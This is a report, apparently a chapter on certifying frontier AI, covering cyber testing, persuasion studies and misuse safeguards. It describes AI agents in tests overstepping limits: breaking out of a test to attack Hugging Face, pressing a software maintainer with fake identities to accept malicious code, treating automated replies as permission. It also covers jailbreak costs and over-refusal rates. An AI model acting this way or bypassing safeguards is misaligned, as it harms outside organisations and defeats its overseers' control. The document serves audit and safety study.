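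Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A certifier should therefore test what an agent does after an ambiguous answer, because asking for permission gives little protection if the agent treats almost any reply as approval.

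OpenAI reported nearly the opposite ranking. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether models exceed their limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

Part of the difference may come from what each test counts. A model needs both willingness and skill to complete a supply-chain attack, so a less able model could try just as often but finish less often. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unauthorised attack activities at a higher rate overall. OpenAI based its test on a known incident, and a model could behave well in similar situations but still overstep in unfamiliar ones. Astra may also have noticed signs that AISI's test was simulated and acted differently as a result.

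OpenAI also simulated ordinary work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the security company Socket, reports that monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra searched for passwords or other credentials more often than Sol did. The lower total is evidence in Astra's favour, but even this rate could mean many incidents for a product with millions of users.

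A certificate should report a model's ability to attack separately from its tendency to attack unasked, because the two call for different protections. Account checks and classifiers can stop a customer who asks for an attack. An agent that attacks unasked may be working for an honest customer or inside the developer's own company, so the protection has to come from limits on what the agent can reach. The certificate might state that a named version completed a specified cyber range in 12 of 12 runs when told to attack, and that it attacked forbidden targets in a given share of runs when told to leave them alone.

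### When tests reached real organisations

Auditors are responsible for containing the test, since they remove a model's safeguards and give it a reason to attack. In its September report, AISI cited four recent incidents, involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself, in which models under test had attacked real targets.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other and from the outside world, but METR's August investigation found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

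In Anthropic's simpler incident, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations after someone misconfigured a test environment run by another company and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July, although the tests went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). AISI cited a Reuters report from 5 August, based on The Information's coverage, that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

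The best-documented case comes from AISI's own testing. AISI ran one type of challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious incident, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

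AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks they could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits. Better instructions might have helped, but some agents exceeded their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

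The agents also influenced one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. This is a safety problem, and it also means the runs were not independent, so the 21% could be misleading.

AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring of unusual network traffic, because AISI had no system for monitoring this test while it ran. AISI later told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted and remove what the agent had left behind.

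### A checklist for containing tests

These cases suggest several conditions that an auditor should meet before a cyber test begins:

- The test network has no internet connection unless the auditor has justified one, and then it reaches only approved addresses. Agents in different runs cannot exchange messages or leave files for one another.
- A second person checks the configuration, and someone confirms that the task is solvable by the intended route.
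- The instructions state which systems the agent may attack and how it may use any outside connection. The isolation must still hold if the agent ignores them.
- Staff or software watch the agent's actions live and can block any that go out of bounds.
- A named person is on duty throughout and can stop all the runs at once, without the developer's permission. The team rehearses this before the test.
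- The auditor has a plan for promptly telling affected organisations, the developer and any relevant authority, for preserving the records and for removing whatever the agent left behind.

AISI has promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks. It ran Zero Energy without internet access and monitored the models separately, according to the Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* from cursdeguvernare.ro. The router error could have been far more serious if the range had been online, so isolation is still useful even when experts have reviewed the set-up.

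A model may score low on an offline test simply because it could not download a tool it would normally use. This cannot explain a high score, so an auditor could begin offline and open a few approved connections only if the model fails. A full simulation is even safer for testing whether a model attacks without being asked, but the model may notice that the environment is simulated.

### Defenders need the same abilities

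Security staff use the same skills as attackers, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. A model that refuses all such work also fails the people who protect hospitals and power companies. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, the safeguards of American frontier models hindered its staff, who turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

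Developers try to resolve this by giving the strongest abilities to selected defenders first. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes how Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to a group that included the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to let them repair important software before comparable tools spread. OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but the company plans to give approved users less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

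These programmes favour large, well-known organisations, whose fixes can protect everyone who uses their software. But a small hospital still has to install those fixes, and its own network may have weaknesses that no outside software company will look for. Wider access would help more defenders, but it would also create more accounts that criminals could steal or employees could misuse. A certifier would need to assess the restricted version separately, because results for the public version would reveal little about what an approved user could do.

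The head start is also short. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and expects models with cyber abilities like Astra's to become openly available during 2027. Defenders may then be able to use them without a developer's approval, but attackers will be able to as well. The NCSC advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours, since many that cannot join a restricted programme can still install fixes made by others.

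## Testing for persuasion and manipulation

AI developers disagree about whether persuasion counts as a catastrophic risk. The EU Code requires its signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its safety framework in September 2025. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks before a release. Persuasion is easier to test directly than assistance with weapons, because volunteers can safely talk to a persuasive model and then report what they think. It is harder to decide how much persuasion, and what kind, is dangerous.

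### Whether persuasion belongs on the list

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cyber-attacks, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Its highest level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, as Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit the five criteria its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets for the risks the company tracks, but did not say which ones persuasion fails. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Harm is "net new" if nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

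OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the harm from manipulative models as slower than in other areas and says society can defend itself, so it advises against very costly security for these models. The company still tracks the risk because misuse of a highly manipulative model could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. The framework calls its threshold for this risk "exploratory" and the research behind it "nascent".

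The two companies therefore differ mainly over what to do about a slow and poorly understood danger. Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. He also cites an evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model, which included a recommendation to reinstate persuasion as at least a research category. That recommendation makes sense, because OpenAI created research categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its five criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons into these categories but left persuasion out.

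An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) defended OpenAI's decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which he considered vaguer than help with weapons and hard to evaluate before release. Large trials since then have shown that researchers can measure persuasion itself quite precisely, but not how to estimate severe harm from those measurements, so his point about vagueness still stands.

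OpenAI has since had to return to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It defines risk tiers for cyber-attacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

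Monitoring can reveal a real campaign, which no laboratory test can do, but it would miss one that used stolen weights. Even on its own servers, OpenAI may see the messages a customer generates without learning who reads them or what effect they have.

### The standard experiment

The most thorough recent persuasion study is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of them from the UK's AISI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 that tested persuasion on 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

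In the first three experiments, each participant first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, or to a control group. The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral topic. This is better than giving them nothing to do, because it separates the effect of the argument from the effect of having a conversation.

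The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, with about six messages from each side. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers calculated the effect:

*effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group, adjusted for starting ratings*

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. If the persuaded group ends at 64 and the control group at 51, the effect is 13 points. The control group's one-point rise shows how much ratings would have drifted anyway.

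The last step is to ask participants again much later, because people may answer politely right after a conversation or soon forget what they heard. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after it in the others.

### Models against expert persuaders

The researchers tried hard to give the human side a fair chance. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI side consisted of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

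| Persuader | Preparation | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
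| AI models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

No individual debater, tournament winner or member of the public had an estimated effect above the AI average. Coaching may have helped the debaters slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Each human group had roughly 1,000 conversations, which gave margins of error of about 1.5 points. An auditor running a trial of this size could therefore hardly tell apart two models that differed by one point.

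The models seem to have won mostly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write at about the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and their factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A certificate would therefore need to state how long the messages were, since the same model can be much less persuasive in a product that limits message length.

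The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so Claude's effect was more than three times as large. The difference of about 15 pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

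Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered the later survey on policy, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered the donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the donors gave. The follow-up is weaker evidence than the original experiments because the researchers had not registered it in advance, but they found no sign that dropouts explained the models' remaining advantage.

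### The cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, compared ways to make a model more persuasive. The most effective strategy was telling it to provide a lot of information, so the 2026 experiments used that instruction. Further training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasiveness tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

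In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them against web searches. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. This suggests that false claims also helped to persuade people, though a correlation across 13 groups is not proof.

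Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Auditors therefore can't detect deception by asking people afterwards, and have to check the model's claims independently.

The 2026 experiments may also underestimate what an attacker could achieve, because the models received instructions but, as far as the study describes, no special training for persuasion. An auditor who wanted an upper estimate would have to add that training. Auditors would also need to protect the records of such tests. AISI does not let the researchers share most transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their outcomes to train a more persuasive model.

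### Persuasion, deception and exploitation

A good teacher and a skilled fraudster could both score highly on such an experiment. Suppose three models each try to convince people to move their savings into a fund, and each raises people's willingness to do so by 10 points. One model accurately explains the fund's fees and past returns. Another invents a guarantee against losses. The third learns that a user has just lost their job and plays on their fear of poverty. All three get the same score, although most people would object only to the second and third.

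Fact-checking would catch the invented guarantee, but it might miss the third model, because all of its claims could be true. To detect exploitation, auditors would have to examine the model's methods of persuasion and check whether they work unusually well on vulnerable people.

But differences between groups of people can be ambiguous. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The models might have been taking advantage of ignorance, or the less informed people might have had more to learn. The participants were also paid volunteers, so the results are little evidence of how a chatbot would affect someone who turns to it in a crisis.

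In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind tried to measure separately how far a model changes beliefs or behaviour (efficacy) and how readily it uses manipulative tactics (propensity). The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some involved decisions with real stakes, and the researchers looked for links between particular tactics and participants' choices.

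The design resembles Hackenburg's, except that human persuaders are not the main comparison. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the researchers first measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a non-AI baseline, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction. Afterwards they measured attitudes and behaviour again and explained the experiment to the participants.

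Comparing the two sets of instructions is especially useful to an auditor. If a model manipulates people only when told to, the main danger comes from malicious customers, and safeguards against misuse can address it. If the model also manipulates people without explicit instructions, honest customers could unknowingly expose their own users to manipulation.

A model's propensity to manipulate people can differ from its efficacy at changing their minds. One model might constantly flatter and frighten people but change few minds, while another changes many with accurate arguments. An auditor who certified models on efficacy alone would penalise the accurate model and pass the manipulative one. Measuring propensity, however, requires the auditor to decide which tactics count as manipulation, and reasonable people disagree about that. For example, a vivid description of a disease might be manipulative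 in an advertisement but a fair warning from a doctor.

### From points to people

An average effect of 13 points does not mean that 130 people in every 1,000 changed their minds. All 1,000 might have moved by 13 points, which would leave a firm opponent still opposed, or a few might have moved a long way. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted changes of side, which are easier to interpret. Among people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. After adjustment, the difference was 16.5 percentage points:

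*1,000 opponents × 0.165 = 165 more changes of side with a model than with a human persuader*

This figure applies only to people who hold the conversation, and the experiments paid participants to do so. If 5% of the people a campaign contacted talked for 14 minutes (an invented rate, but not an obviously pessimistic one), 1,000 contacts would lead to 50 conversations and about 8 more people changing sides.

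The number falls further as the effect fades. By the later survey, the models' lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. If changes of side faded at the same rate, about 2 of the 8 would remain after several months. The conversations would therefore affect an election the next day much more than one the next year. Repeated conversations might renew or strengthen the effect, but the experiments did not test this.

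Even small effects can matter if a campaign reaches enough people. A campaign that contacted 10 million opponents at the same 5% rate would hold 500,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, these would take human persuaders almost 117,000 hours, but a model could hold them in parallel. Without the model, many of these people would realistically have no conversation at all, so comparing the model with human experts understates what it adds. However, the campaign would need a way to contact 10 million people, and messaging services can block automated accounts.

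Each participant in the experiments also heard only one side, whereas voters in a real campaign hear several. If both sides used similar models, their effects might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models, which decide what positions their models will argue for. They also see a possible benefit, since small charities and activists could afford skilled advocacy that only richer rivals can buy today.

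These calculations concern mass opinion, but persuasion might also contribute to a catastrophe through a single person. An attacker could use a model to talk an employee into handing over a password, or a misaligned model could mislead its auditors. The agent that pressed a software maintainer during AISI's July cyber tests was attempting this kind of persuasion. An average over thousands of strangers is a poor guide to such cases, because the attacker can choose the target and keep trying for weeks, while the target may have training and colleagues to consult. Testers could study these cases by simulating attempts on employees who have agreed to take part.

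### What threshold an auditor could apply

There is no agreed level of persuasion at which a model becomes dangerous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU Code leaves each company to choose its own limit in advance. In March 2026, the European Commission's taskforce of signatories was still discussing how companies should identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

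Google DeepMind's definition is the most developed starting point. It covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, where additional severe harm could reasonably result. A company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that its new tests for this ability include human participants. An auditor could test for these changes if the company first said how large a change counts as substantial. The harm would be much harder to assess, because nobody has a tested method for converting points on an attitude scale into deaths or economic damage.

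Expert human performance, which has served as a benchmark for biology, would be too low a danger threshold for persuasion. The models in the 2026 experiments, which included ordinary commercial products such as ChatGPT-4o, were already more persuasive on average than world-class debaters. An auditor could still examine a model's safeguards more closely if it outperforms human experts.

A more practical test would compare the new model with an earlier one already on the market, using the same experiment, instructions and topics. The auditor could require a deeper review if the new model did better by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The margin would have to exceed the statistical error, so 3 points would be more sensible than 1. As with weapons tests, the auditor should also include a fixed older model.

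Limits on deception are easier to justify than limits on persuasion. A company could promise that its model, when asked to argue for a policy, makes false claims in no more than a stated share of cases. It could also promise that the model uses none of the manipulative tactics on a published list unless instructed to. An auditor could check both promises without estimating how many people a propaganda campaign might harm. A model that passed could still help someone run such a campaign with accurate but one-sided arguments.

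For now, an auditor could certify a measured result more honestly than a general claim of safety. The auditor might report how far a named version of the model changed the views of a described group in text conversations, how many of its claims were false, and how much of the effect remained after six months. If the company has signed the EU Code, the auditor should also ask to see its unpublished risk tiers for manipulation. If there are none, the auditor can report their absence without deciding where the threshold should be.

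## Testing the safeguards against misuse

When tests show that a model can help make a weapon or break into a network, a certifier can pass it only if its safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. But by December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model proof against such attacks. An auditor therefore has to measure how much effort a bypass takes, how quickly the developer repairs it and how often the safeguards obstruct honest users.

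### The layers and how to test them

Developers combine several safeguards, so that a request that gets past one may still fail at another.

| Safeguard | What it does | How an auditor can test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Switch off the other layers and send harmful and harmless requests |
| Input and output classifiers | Smaller programs scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones | Run them on labelled conversations, including disguised requests |
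| Account checks | The developer confirms who each customer is | Have testers try to open accounts they should not get |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns across conversations | Stage suspicious activity without warning the staff, and time the response |
| Bans | The developer closes accounts that keep making dangerous requests | Measure how long a banned tester takes to return |
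| Restricted access | Only vetted users get versions with fewer limits | Submit unsuitable applications, and inspect the records of approved users |

Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An auditor would see the effect in the capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about which combination of safeguards works best, because researchers are still studying how to measure resistance to new attacks.

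Good results for each layer don't guarantee a good result for the whole system. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 5%. If these failures were independent, only 0.5% of harmful requests would get past both. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the classifiers, and then almost 5% could get through. An auditor has to attack the complete system to measure how many do.

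Account bans make safeguards harder to test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend their time opening new ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their score for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a tester worked for 20 hours and would have lost three accounts, and each replacement takes 10 hours, the bypass is counted as taking 50 hours. Experts have to estimate how long illegal methods, such as using a stolen identity, would take, because testers cannot try them.

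### AISI's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a general procedure, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists its safeguards, which AISI divides into those that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep attackers from using the system at all, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.

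The third step is to collect evidence, for example from fixed sets of questions, automated attacks or red-teaming of the safeguards. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The developer then plans regular retests, since new attacks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and ideally shows its reasoning to outsiders.

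The procedure is sound, but AISI wrote it for developers, who set the requirement and judge whether they have met it. A certifier would have to change who makes those decisions. The requirement also needs a limit. AISI gives the example that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber-attacks with the model. No system that AISI has tested could meet such a requirement if it were read literally. A certifier could instead require the safeguards to stop an attacker with a stated level of skill, time and money.

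### Harmful requests blocked and harmless ones answered

The simplest measures are the share of harmful requests that a system blocks and the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. Both are needed, because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on the first.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 52 models refused harmful biology requests and answered harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer, and the researchers sent each request ten times. The share of harmful requests refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless requests, the lowest share of any model, while most models answered more than 98%.

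The harmless set deliberately includes many questions close to dangerous subjects, and Sonnet 4.6's refusals were concentrated on those questions. It would therefore refuse far less than a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

An average can also hide a gap in the safeguards on one topic. A single topic, which the researchers did not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the harmful requests that the four most cautious models answered. Auditors should therefore report results by topic, at least to the developer and the regulator.

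Results can also change quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, weeks after the first test, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% with almost no change in its answers to harmless requests. Developers can therefore sometimes improve safety with little effect on honest users.

The researchers sent each request directly, without trying to evade the safeguards, and did not judge whether the answers were accurate. A low refusal rate is therefore good evidence of weak safeguards, but a high rate is only weak evidence that a system would withstand a determined attacker.

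### A hundred false alarms for each true one

As with the nuclear classifier, most alarms are false when malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. In 10 million requests, there would be 100 malicious ones:

*true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95*

*false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000*

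*false alarms per true alarm = 10,000 ÷ 95 ≈ 105*

A system that wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests may be acceptable if it only blocks those requests, because the rest still go through. But a flag is a poor basis for closing an account or calling the police, because a customer who sends 1,000 legitimate requests a year would have nearly a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

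People therefore have to review the serious cases. If the 10 million requests arrived in one day and each alarm took three minutes to check, the developer would need about 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. With ten reviewers, most alarms would go unread, including most of the true ones. An auditor should ask how many alarms the system raises, how many staff review them and how long the oldest unread alarm has been waiting.

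A second, more careful classifier could reduce the work. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which two reviewers could handle. The share of malicious requests caught would fall from 95% to about 90%. This calculation assumes that the second classifier doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which the auditor would have to check.

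### How much effort a bypass takes

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI credits this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards and faster repairs. Seven hours is still less than a working day for an expert, though AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

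The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests that safeguards are easier to build for subjects with few legitimate uses, which could leave cyber-attacks and persuasion harder to guard against. More capable models are not reliably better protected either. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. A certifier should therefore require separate results for each risk area and each model.

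The hours people need to find a jailbreak may also become a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, an auditor also needs to know how much the search costs to run.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models to estimate what an attacker with its software would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. Grok 4.5 failed in every area for $58, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than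 $14,000.

The comparison is useful because all four models faced the same attacks. The $14,000 figure is less reassuring than it looks, since Clymer and colleagues assume that even a novice attacker may have almost $30,000. FAR.AI's main figures are also based on attackers making little effort, and for some models skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI warns that a model which passes "is not certified secure".

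### From effort to attackers who succeed

Clymer and colleagues connect these measurements to actual harm. They describe a hypothetical developer that wants to make a safety case that its safeguards keep the risk below a limit. The developer needs to estimate how many attackers would give up because of the extra work the safeguards create.

The calculation begins with the model without safeguards. Suppose a harmful project needs answers to 60 requests, and an attacker makes two useful requests a day. The project takes 30 days. If the red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds 60 days of work over the whole project, the total becomes:

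*days needed = 60 ÷ 2 + 60 = 90*

Experts then estimate how many attackers would persist that long. In an invented example, 100 people start such a project each year, and each person who persists to the end has a 5% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 180 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 2.0 |
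| Model with safeguards | 90 | 10 | 0.5 |

The safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the model adds each year from 1.8 to 0.3, removing five-sixths of the added risk. The certifier can multiply the 0.3 by the harm per success to get the added expected harm, then compare that with its limit. Clymer and colleagues use continuous curves instead of three fixed points, because the chance of success rises gradually with time, but the reasoning is the same.

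The answer depends heavily on guesses about attackers. If 20 people would persist for 90 days instead of 10, the AI model would add 0.8 successful attacks a year, almost three times as many. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it treats attackers as independent, although one could sell a jailbreak to the others. A developer can choose cautious values throughout, but too much caution could burden companies with false warnings.

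Even so, the method is better than judging a figure such as "seven hours" by instinct, because the developer must state its assumptions and an auditor can change them. The method also depends on a good red team. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers, know how the safeguards work, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the developer.

### Noticing and repairing a bypass

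In the example, a universal jailbreak that anyone could copy might cut the extra work from 60 days to two. Nearly all of the 40 people would then persist, and the safeguards would be almost useless until the developer fixed them.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In their simulation, a month is fast enough because novices still need months to complete their projects, so the risk crosses the limit only about three months after a universal jailbreak appears. A month would be far too slow for an attack on a poorly defended network, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished AISI's hardest cyber range in less than a day.

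An auditor can measure how a developer responds to a new jailbreak by running an unannounced drill. Testers would use the jailbreak from ordinary accounts while the auditor recorded when the developer noticed, when it stopped the attack and how many harmful answers the model gave before then. Detection and repair should be timed separately, because a company that repairs flaws within a day may take weeks to learn of them.

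In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The US government restricted foreign access, and Anthropic shut the model down three days after launch, according to Lacsina in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added a classifier that redirects suspicious requests to an older model.

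Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others. The episode also provides no evidence that Anthropic's own monitoring would have caught the flaw.

### Who should test, and what bounties add

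CAISI evaluated both the old and the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned. That was a better check than Anthropic's word alone, but it came after the original launch. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials improvising when they feared people could get around the safeguards. A certifier would need to arrange such tests before release, with a budget and a list of risk areas agreed in advance.

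The developer's own team should test first because it knows the system best and can repair flaws immediately. An independent red team should then attack the finished product, and a government institute could cover subjects that involve secret information. Even an organisation with a large financial interest, such as Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, can report an inconvenient flaw, but a certifier can't rely on that happening.

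Bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic started one on the HackerOne platform after the Fable 5 episode. Bounties attract more people and ideas than any audit team, and they continue after the audit ends. Clymer and colleagues see them as a possible form of continuous testing. The hypothetical developer they describe would also buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price fell to what a novice might pay.

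A bounty programme that receives no reports of flaws is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, the reward may be too small, or few skilled people may have tried. Ordinary programmes record successes but not the hours people spent on failed attempts, which an auditor needs to estimate how much effort a bypass takes. Some people who find a jailbreak may prefer to sell it or keep it rather than report it. Most participants also can't judge whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, and a developer has good reason not to show them the correct answers.

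An auditor could solve part of the problem by inviting a smaller, vetted group, paying them for their time as well as for success, and recording their hours. The open programme could continue alongside this group as a source of warnings.

### The cost to biologists and security researchers

Tighter safeguards often get in the way of legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new Fable 5 classifier would flag some legitimate coding requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Some people in those fields develop vaccines or treat poisoning. The 85% figure doesn't show whether harmful requests now get through more often, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests on harmful requests after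 such a change.

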